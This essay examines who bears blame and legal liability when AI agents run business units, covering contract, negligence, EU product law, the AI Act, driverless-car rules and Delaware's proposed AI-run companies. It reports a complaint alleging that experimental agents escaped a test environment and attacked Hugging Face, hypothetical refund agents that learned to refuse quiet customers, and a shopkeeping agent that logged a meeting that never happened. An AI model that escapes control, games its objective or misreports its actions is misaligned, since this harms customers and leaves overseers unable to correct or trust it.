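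In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was put on probation.

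The driver deserved some blame, since police believed a television programme had been streaming on the driver's phone. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished software on public roads with one person as the backup, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Arizona's authorities allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Blaming only the driver left out people who had more control.

Elish examined a few famous accidents, largely through American press coverage, so her article shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. They are not inevitable, since regulators fined the bank after the Citigroup error even though a trader had typed the wrong number. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display had indicated to the technicians that no dose had been delivered, and investigators had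 already traced the accidents to the software by the time the press reported them.

Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident. It also matters whether the operator could detect the problem. The Therac-25 technicians had no way to see the fault, whereas the pilots had warnings in front of them.

Over six months, a refunds overseer who checks 100 random decisions a day will have opened about 45 of the 9,000 wrong refusals and passed most of them, because each looked reasonable. The retailer could then truthfully tell the newspaper that a human reviewer had approved dozens of these decisions, which would leave the overseer open to blame. Giving the overseer a screen full of warnings but no power to act on them would make them even easier to blame.

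### When it is fair to blame an accountable person

Naming an accountable person in advance could keep blame away from the overseer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. The refunds director could sign a similar pledge.

Signing can oblige someone to answer questions and bear consequences, which closes the gap in accountability, but it doesn't by itself make them guilty. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor has done nothing wrong. The undertaking may still prevent harm, because a director who expects to answer for every refusal has a reason to insist on the caller. It is less useful if the retailer gives the title to a junior manager who lacks the authority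 to insist.

For the director to deserve blame for the 9,000 refusals, the retailer must have given them a fair chance to prevent or stop them. That requires:

- **knowledge** of how the agents learn and where they are likely to fail
- **information** from outside the agents' records, such as calls to refused customers
- **skill** to recognise that a refusal can follow every rule and still be wrong
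- **time** to look into it
- **authority and money** to change the training or halt the refusals without risking their job
- **a real choice** about whether to accept the post on those terms

A director who has information about the unit and authority over it but never checks on it deserves blame for that. If the board refused to pay for a caller and the director said so in writing, the board deserves most of the blame. A director who had no information and no authority is to blame, at most, for accepting the title, and even that depends on whether they could afford to refuse it.

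Shabad's condition is that a person must have understood a decision and been able to choose differently, which suits blame better than accountability. The director could not have understood each refusal, but could have understood the decision to let the agents learn from customers' silence.

These conditions also show how to tell an accountable person from a scapegoat before anything goes wrong. The retailer can ask whether the director would know about a harmful pattern by tomorrow morning, and what they would have to do to stop it then. If the director would not see it until the monthly figures and would then have to ask the vendor for help, the appointment mainly protects everyone else from blame.

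### Harm that is nobody's fault

If the retailer had met all these conditions and the caller had found the pattern after a fortnight, about 700 people would still have been wrongly refused, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept some such gaps in responsibility. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, society's duty is to reduce the total risk and to keep each person's risk as low as technically feasible.

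Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object to leaving engineers to decide how much risk is reasonable. Engineers may believe they did enough when the people affected would disagree. A low overall error rate can also hide unfairness. If the clerks had got 1.5% of decisions wrong and the agents got 1% wrong, there would be 100 fewer mistakes a day, but customers who wrote in halting English could still be much worse off.

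In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it may feel guilty for years, however carefully she chose. Handing the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

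Relieving people of guilt also removes one of their reasons to look for a second bed. Someone must still decide which patients the machine should favour, and that person can be blamed for deciding badly. Danaher's argument is therefore strongest where people have openly debated the priorities and no amount of extra care would remove the conflict.

The 9,000 refusals were different because paying those customers would have wronged nobody, and one employee with a telephone could have found most of them in time. If the retailer had hired that employee, a customer who still lost $40 could not fairly insist that somebody was to blame. She could still ask for the money, which the law may require the retailer to pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

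## Whom the law holds liable today

A customer who paid for goods that never arrived does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In Britain and the European Union, a retailer generally bears the risk of losing goods it sends to a consumer until she has them, so it owes her the goods or her money back. The law is the same whether a clerk or an AI agent refused her claim.

A contract claim is therefore the easiest way to hold a company liable for a unit it has automated, but it only helps customers who bring one. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 customers whom the retrained agents wrongly refused go to small-claims court, and each wins $40 plus a $125 court fee. The retailer pays them $14,850 in total and keeps about $356,000 that it owes to the others. The agents had learned to refuse people who seldom dispute a decision, and such people seldom sue either. Class actions can combine small claims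 into one case, but many American consumer contracts rule them out.

### A chatbot's promise

A company may also have to pay for what its software tells customers. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications made after travel.

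Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

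Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with good testing records might have defended itself better.

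The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, about fifteen months after the flights. Its decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay but did not order it to fix the chatbot. An employee had already told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

### Reasonable care in an unattended unit

When a unit's failure injures someone or damages property, the victim can sue for negligence. Suppose twelve customers return the same model of kettle over a summer and mention that it sparked. The agents refund each one within a minute, as the rules require, but don't report the sparks to anyone. The retailer sells 2,000 more kettles, and one sets fire to a kitchen. The kitchen's owner could argue that the retailer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the fire.

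American judges sometimes use a test of reasonable care that comes from a case about an unattended boat. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if:

B < P × L

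Here B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and it made the owner bear part of the loss.

The retailer could pay someone to read every message that mentions sparks, smoke or burns. If that costs $10,000 a year and a kitchen fire costs $60,000, the retailer must do it under the test if it would prevent more than one fire every six years. The retailer would not be excused by showing that its competitors employ no one to do this. In an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios to receive storm warnings, although most owners did not supply radios.

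### When there is no careless employee

The owner of the kitchen would have an easier case if clerks had staffed the unit. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. If a clerk had carelessly ignored the reports of sparks, the owner would not need to show that the clerk's managers had done anything wrong.

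An AI agent can't be negligent in this sense, because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that negligence and vicarious liability traditionally presume a chain of human causation. Without a careless employee, the claimant has to prove that the company was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agents. The retailer might respond by showing that it tested them on thousands of past claims and bought the model from a reputable vendor. The same mistake could therefore cost a company less after it automates.

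Courts can narrow this gap. Chesterman writes that when an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of its user, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. This works well for contracts and public statements, where a court asks what the company promised or said, but less well for negligence, because the claimant still has to show that someone used the tool carelessly.

A court may also infer carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show which worker had let it go. Barrels rarely fall on people unless somebody has been careless. The inference is weaker when an agent with a known error rate of 1% makes a mistake, because such mistakes happen even in a well-run unit.

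Chesterman would strengthen existing law with traceable code, strict oversight duties and a requirement that companies have the money to pay for potential harm. A strict rule would spare the kitchen's owner from having to investigate the retailer's software. It would also make careful companies pay for some errors they could not reasonably have prevented, as employers already do when their staff make mistakes.

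### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred a defence much like Air Canada's. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. In the kettle case, the retailer could not argue that the agents acted on their own when they ignored the sparks, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, that the wiring would have caused the fire anyway, or that the kettle's maker deserves most of the blame.

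The owner of the kitchen would still have to prove that the retailer was negligent. AB 316 stops a company from using the absence of a human decision as an excuse, but does not make the company liable for an AI agent's mistakes the way it is liable for a clerk's.

### Claims against the maker

The kitchen's owner might do better to sue the kettle's maker, because product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

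Under EU law, a manufacturer is liable for defects in its products even if its factory has no workers. If a phone catches fire because of a defect, its maker is liable whether a worker, a robot or a design error caused the defect. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. A shop that cannot name a responsible company inside the EU within a month of being asked may have to pay instead.

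The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. An automated factory's part-by-part records could therefore help an injured customer, provided someone can interpret them.

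For products that keep learning, like the lifts Matthias imagined, courts must consider how that learning affects safety. While a maker controls a product's software updates, it also remains responsible for defects caused by those updates or by a lack of necessary safety updates. But it can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may become important if a system learns something dangerous that no available test would have found.

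The directive covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover a wrongly refused refund or an unfair dismissal, so it leaves out many of the harms an automated office is likely to cause. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in other cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

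### The AI Act's oversight duties

These rules can make a company pay damages, but they don't require it to have anyone watching its software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they behave oddly, guard against automation bias, override their decisions and stop them.

Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell its maker and the authorities about risks and incidents.

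These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. The law firm VdA gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI that is built into regulated products or serves as their safety component.

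The refunds agents would probably not count as high-risk, because ordinary retail refunds are not among the uses the Act lists. They would count if they decided claims for essential state benefits. An agent like Luna, which hired staff and recommended a dismissal, would also count if it worked in the EU.

Even where the duties apply, they may not preserve much of the old clerks' knowledge. The Act requires overseers to be competent, but does not require them to do any of the work themselves. Six months of logs would only just cover the first of the unfair refusals the newspaper uncovered.

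### Directors who hear nothing

When a company pays damages or a fine, its shareholders bear most of the cost. Directors may have to pay personally if they fail to monitor the company, but claimants find this hard to prove. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), from Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated. Under that case and later ones, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance and other central risks. They breach this duty if they make no such effort or consciously ignore the system's warnings, but not if they are merely careless. In 2023 a Delaware court confirmed that senior executives owe a similar duty within their own areas.

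In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a manufacturer whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received test results that showed contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

Blue Bell's staff had the information, but the board had no system for receiving it. An automated unit could have an excellent reporting system but nobody to notice what it should report. If the retailer's board received a monthly report from an AI monitor that gave an error rate of 1% but omitted the sparking kettles, a *Caremark* claim would probably fail, because the directors had set up a system and ignored no warning. A claim would be stronger if the board had removed the clerks without asking how it would learn of safety complaints.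 Even then, shareholders would sue on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company, not to the owner of the burnt kitchen.

Britain puts more pressure on individuals in finance. Its Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Regulators have to prove this, and have seldom penalised managers for failures of oversight.

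One of the few cases, that of the bank TSB, bears directly on automated units. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system supplied by a sister company. The system failed and left many customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to check the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

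By the same reasoning, a manager whose unit runs on AI agents could not rely on the vendor's word that they work, or on a monitor from the same vendor. With no staff to report problems, reasonable steps would have to include other sources of information, such as calls to refused customers, planted faults and a complaints channel that the agents cannot close. The manager should also keep a record of the questions they ask and the answers they get.

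Regulators will probably judge whether a manager acted reasonably partly by what other competent managers do. If every bank relies on the same kind of dashboard, a manager who does so will look reasonable. A court rejected a similar defense from tug owners who followed common practice by not carrying radios, but only after a storm had sunk two barges.

### Crimes that require intent

Many serious crimes, such as fraud, require proof of what someone knew or intended. If the refunds director had ordered a hundred clerks to refuse valid claims, prosecutors would have the order and the clerks' testimony as evidence of intent. The agents produced a similar result when they learned to refuse quiet customers, but no one at the retailer intended it. If the director later found the pattern and left it in place because the monthly figures looked good, prosecutors could try to prove knowledge from that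 date, but the director would have had little reason to record the discovery in writing.

Prosecuting the company would not necessarily avoid this problem. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of their work, at least partly to benefit the company. English law traditionally required a guilty mind among a company's most senior people, and since December 2023 it has also counted the guilty minds of other senior managers for economic crimes. Both rules make the company liable through a human being. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), the researchers Hoel and Aguirre warn that evidence of a software-run company's intent would be in logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Even if prosecutors found incriminating evidence there, a court would have to decide whether software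 can intend anything.

Newer offences do not always solve the problem. Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain has been criminally liable if a person associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An associated person can be an employee or a contractor, but an AI agent probably isn't a person.

Some offences do not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem, even though he had told subordinates to deal with it. His fine was $250. Such rules suit automated units because liability depends on who could have prevented the harm. But most legal systems reserve them for particular kinds of danger, and harsh penalties would be hard to justify for someone who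 did nothing blameworthy.

In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of endangering the public. It alleges that in July hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. A person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face's computers could face criminal prosecution. The state's civil claims, under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, do not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

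The complaint argues instead that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they resemble the tracing arguments that philosophers use.

### Who gets the ticket when there is no driver

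Traffic law used to depend on a driver too. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Parking fines did not raise this problem because they go to the car's registered owner. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that the company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008.

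The fines averaged about $115 a ticket. Waymo's tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. The fleet may have grown just as quickly, but the fines did not stop its cars from parking illegally.

California's AB 1777 (2024) created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for moving violations. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue this notice to the manufacturer, meaning the company that makes the self-driving technology. An earlier version of the bill (California, *Bill Text*) would have had police cite the manufacturer instead. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. A manufacturer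 that doesn't may lose its permit.

The notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, critics pointed out that the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives one. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, replied that enough notices would help the department track safety and adjust permits.

AB 1777 also requires companies to have remote staff who can answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and immobilise a car. If officials need to clear an area, the company must direct its fleet away within two minutes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that the department can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive.

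The state imposed a restriction of this kind in November 2026. That spring, Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in May. It then recalled 3,871 cars to update their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that the company began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

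On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The department called them an "imminent hazard" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had effectively corrected the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Its cars continued to operate on California's city streets.

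The department could act without waiting for an injury, identifying a careless engineer or establishing intent. It also dealt with the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers lose their licences one at a time. That makes sense because thousands of Waymos run on the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in many.

The ban still depends on people who can judge whether a correction works. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions before the November incidents occurred. The earlier fix was evidently not enough, so the department now needs better evidence than another assurance that the company has updated its software.

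### What the rules secure

| Rule | Payment to victims | Explanation | Punishment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and misrepresentation | Yes, if they claim | Little | No | Left to the company |
| Negligence, with AB 316 | If they prove carelessness | Through evidence in court | Rarely | Encouraged by the cost of claims |
| EU product liability | For injury, property and data | Through disclosure in court | No | Encouraged by the cost of claims |
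| AI Act oversight duties, once they apply | No | Logs and incident reports | Fines | Required for high-risk systems |
| *Caremark* duties | No, damages go to the company | Through evidence in court | Directors may have to pay | Encouraged by the risk of claims |
| Senior Managers regime | No | Managers must show what they did | Fines and bans | Encouraged by the risk of penalties |
| California's driverless car rules | Backed by $5 million in insurance or equivalent | Notices and incident data | Loss of permits | Required before restrictions end |

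The law is best at securing compensation for serious physical harm, such as a kitchen fire, because the victim has good reason to sue and someone to sue. It is much worse at securing compensation when a unit takes $40 each from thousands of people. Victims often get an explanation only after a claim reaches court, and even then it depends on experts who can interpret the records. Punishment usually falls on the company, partly because few individuals know enough to be guilty.

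Faults are most reliably corrected where a company needs permission to operate and a regulator can withdraw part of it. A consumer regulator could similarly bar the retailer's agents from refusing claims until the retailer showed that their refusals were fair. But California acted within six days partly because the faults occurred in public, one of them in front of highway patrol officers. Each refused refund appears only on one customer's screen, so a regulator with the same powers would probably take far longer to act.

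## Companies whose legal manager is an AI

Anyone who pursues the retailer for long enough will reach its directors, who are people. Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*. But lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina are considering whether to allow companies headed by an AI agent. If they do, the retailer could turn its refunds unit into a separate company with an owner but no human manager.

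### What existing law may already allow

Some legal scholars think a company can already operate without any people. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Shawn Bayern pointed to the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like. In his plan, one person forms an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act on a program's output, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no human controls it. Where state law would dissolve an LLC with no members, two LLCs could own each other.

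Lynn LoPucki accepted this reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. Software doesn't fear punishment, so such companies would suit criminals, and states that compete for registration fees would have little reason to ban them. Another scholar, Matthew Scherer, disputed the reading. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement that left a company with no owner.

### Delaware's draft

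The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member, who would designate an AI agent as its manager. The agent would run the business and could bind the company.

The draft rules out only one business, banking. A reporter from Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do that in practice.

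AICs would begin in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a state committee can exempt participants from particular rules. An agency could veto exemptions from the rules it administers, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each test could last up to 24 months. The Act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

During the trial, an AIC could do business only with other legal entities. A shop like Andon Market, which sells to people who walk in, would not qualify. But the retailer could probably hire an AIC to settle its refund claims, because the AIC's contract would be with the retailer. Customers whose claims the AIC refused would not be party to that contract, although the application must describe the risks to such third parties.

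According to Delaware News, a resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft the legislation by January 2026. Markovic reports that the June draft has since cleared a subcommittee. But Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

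### What the software knew and intended

Courts would struggle to decide what software knew or meant, so under the draft, they would start by presuming that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

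For a large language model, this presumed knowledge covers a great deal. Project Vend's shopkeeper was ready to sign an illegal onion contract until an employee objected. Its training data very probably included the 1958 law banning such contracts, so a court would presume that an AIC in its place knew about the ban. A human shopkeeper could plead ignorance of the law, which can matter when the penalty depends on a knowing breach.

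The presumptions would be less useful against agents that had learned to refuse customers who seldom complain. Anyone could foresee that a refused customer would not get her money, but the unfairness would be in the pattern of refusals. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the agent could have derived that pattern from its training.

The manager would also have to document each of its actions in a signed record, and the member would have to keep business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The EU's AI Act requires only six months of logs. But the draft does not require the agent to record its reasons, and a signature does not guarantee that an entry is true. For example, Project Vend's shopkeeper once recorded a meeting that never took place.

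### One million dollars of capital and eight million of harm

The main attraction of an AIC is that it protects its member from liability. Zeberkiewicz compares it to any LLC, which people form so that the owners "are not automatically liable" for the company's debts. Under section 81-303, the AIC alone owes its debts. If it had adequate capital when it did the harm, a claimant could not hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent.

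A member would lose this protection by using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or by letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The courts' presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, so a claimant would probably still have to show what the member itself knew. The member would also remain liable under other law for its own conduct, such as carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent.

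Sections 81-402 and 81-403 then seem to take much of the protection away. The member must put in enough cash to give the AIC adequate capital and must add more whenever the AIC needs it. One of the tests of adequate capital is:

total assets > total liabilities, including contingent ones + minimum capital

Delaware's Secretary of State sets the minimum. If the member fails to pay, a creditor can enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf.

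Suppose an AIC has $1 million in cash, no debts and a minimum capital of $500,000. Its agent orders the wrong chemical for a client's factory, and the resulting fire does $8 million of damage to a neighbour's warehouse. If limited liability applies, the neighbour can recover at most $1 million, or 12.5% of the loss.

But the AIC now needs more than $8.5 million in assets and has only $1 million. The member therefore has to add just over $7.5 million, and the neighbour, as a creditor, can sue to enforce this. The AIC could then pay for the warehouse in full.

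| How a court resolves the conflict | Member's other assets | Member pays in | Neighbour recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield prevails | Any amount | Nothing | $1 million |
| The top-up duty prevails | $20 million | $7.5 million | $8 million |
| The top-up duty prevails | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

The two rules conflict. The shield covers liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", while section 81-403 makes the member liable for any required contribution. A court could decide that the top-up is the member's own debt, which the shield doesn't cover. It could also decide that the duty applies only while the member wants the AIC to keep trading, because otherwise the shield would protect hardly anyone who could afford to pay. The second reading would fit Zeberkiewicz's comparison with an LLC, but it would make the creditors' right to enforce the duty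 of little use.

Slow faults can use up an AIC's capital before anyone notices. If the agent in the same AIC overcharged business clients by $12,000 a day, the refunds owed would use up the $500,000 cushion in about 42 days. From then on, the AIC would have too little capital, and the member would lose part of the shield for any later overcharging, even if no one had noticed the fault.

The draft also gives the member a duty of care towards the AIC. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself for breaking that duty. A court-appointed receiver might be able to bring the claim once the AIC was winding up.

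### An owner that must be another company

The general rules for AICs would allow an individual to be the member, but no individual could own an AIC directly during the sandbox trial. Under the sandbox rules, an applicant must be an entity formed under Delaware law, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The successful applicant becomes the AIC's sole member.

This could help victims, since a large corporation is more likely than an individual to have $7.5 million. But an LLC with no employees and few assets could also apply. It would have to prove that it was adequately capitalised, but the draft defines that term only in relation to an AIC's finances and does not clearly require the member to keep its own finances at that level. Other companies could be the members of that LLC. The draft stops one AIC from owning another, but if Bayern is right, software could control an ordinary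 LLC that owned an AIC.

The draft does give some roles to individuals. The applicant must name one as its point of contact, and the member must designate another as its representative. The registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC, must have an officer or manager who is generally at its Delaware office during business hours.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires an AIC's registered agent, the firm that receives its post, to hold a business licence and already serve more than 50 other entities. The person who represents the AIC's owner only has to be a living human being. The draft does not require that person to understand the AI agent, control it or answer for what it does, although the committee could add such conditions.

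The lack of people would matter most if the AI agent failed. The member would have 30 days to designate a new agent and would have to run the business itself until then. An LLC with no staff couldn't do that, and even a large company might no longer employ anyone who knew how.

### Stopping an AIC, and seeing inside one

Each applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent. The Sandbox Administrator (the Secretary of State or a designee) could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was about to harm Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal only to the sandbox committee.

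These powers go beyond an ordinary state's power over companies, which some scholars consider sufficient. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments have an off-switch for any AI-run corporation because they can dissolve it. A dissolved company can no longer own property or make contracts, but the same software can go on working for another company. The sworn ability to terminate the agent is therefore more useful, though the draft, unlike the EU's rules for trading firms, does not require anyone to test it.

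The administrator also has to learn of a problem before acting on it. Participants must promptly report adverse events and hand over records on request, but an AI agent might well write those reports for a participant with no staff.

The public would learn much less, because Section 8011 keeps records that the state obtains from participants out of the public record, with exceptions for other agencies, grand juries and court cases. If the administrator shares a complaint or the results of an investigation with another agency, the participant may not publish either unless the law requires it. The committee may issue interim reports and must publish a final one within six months of the last test.

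A business about to sign a contract with an AIC would learn the member's name, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse the product. It would not learn whether anyone else had complained. If the contract led to a dispute, only Delaware's Court of Chancery could hear it. Appeals go to the state's Supreme Court. That court's Chief Justice, or a designee, would sit on the committee that had approved the AIC.

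### Argentina's human promoter

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a bolder version, in which AI agents would run companies completely (Landymore, 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*). Milei conceded in the *Financial Times* that letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable environments "entails real risks", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*.

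Stanciuc (2026) explained in July, in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, that the bill itself would still require each company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter is usually the person who sets a company up. In December, Markovic still described the Argentine plan as a proposal by Milei and did not report that it had become law.

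In the warehouse example, Argentina's promoter would owe the $7 million that the company could not pay. That would give a wealthy promoter a strong reason to understand the agent before letting it order chemicals. A promoter whose only asset was a $200,000 flat might be just as frightened, but the neighbour would recover only $1.2 million in total. Unlimited liability also gives wealthy people a reason to pay someone else to be the promoter.

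### Whether an AIC would give victims anyone new to sue

Delaware's officials present the AIC as a way to increase accountability. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They add that the modern corporation was also contested at first.

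Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the issue, told a June meeting that AI agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. He said Morgan Stanley, for example, was already giving agents access to its trading platforms.

In most cases, existing law already makes someone liable. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and California's AB 316 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. If an agent working directly for a large bank causes $8 million of harm, a successful claimant can collect from the bank. But if the bank moves the agent into a company managed by an AI (an AIC), the claimant may be able to collect only from the AIC's capital.

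The bank could get similar protection today by setting up an ordinary LLC and having AI agents do its work. Delaware sets no minimum capital for an LLC, whereas the AIC would have capital rules, registration, presumptions about knowledge and intent, and an owner that has sworn it can terminate the agent. A claimant could be better off against an AIC than against an LLC, but would usually be worse off than against the company behind it.

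The proposal's sponsors have interests of their own. John Nay runs Norm Ai, an AI company. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, as Secretary of State, would chair the sandbox committee and set the minimum capital. She has said that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues, about a third of which already come from company taxes and fees. A high capital minimum would protect victims better but drive away some of the companies that pay those fees.

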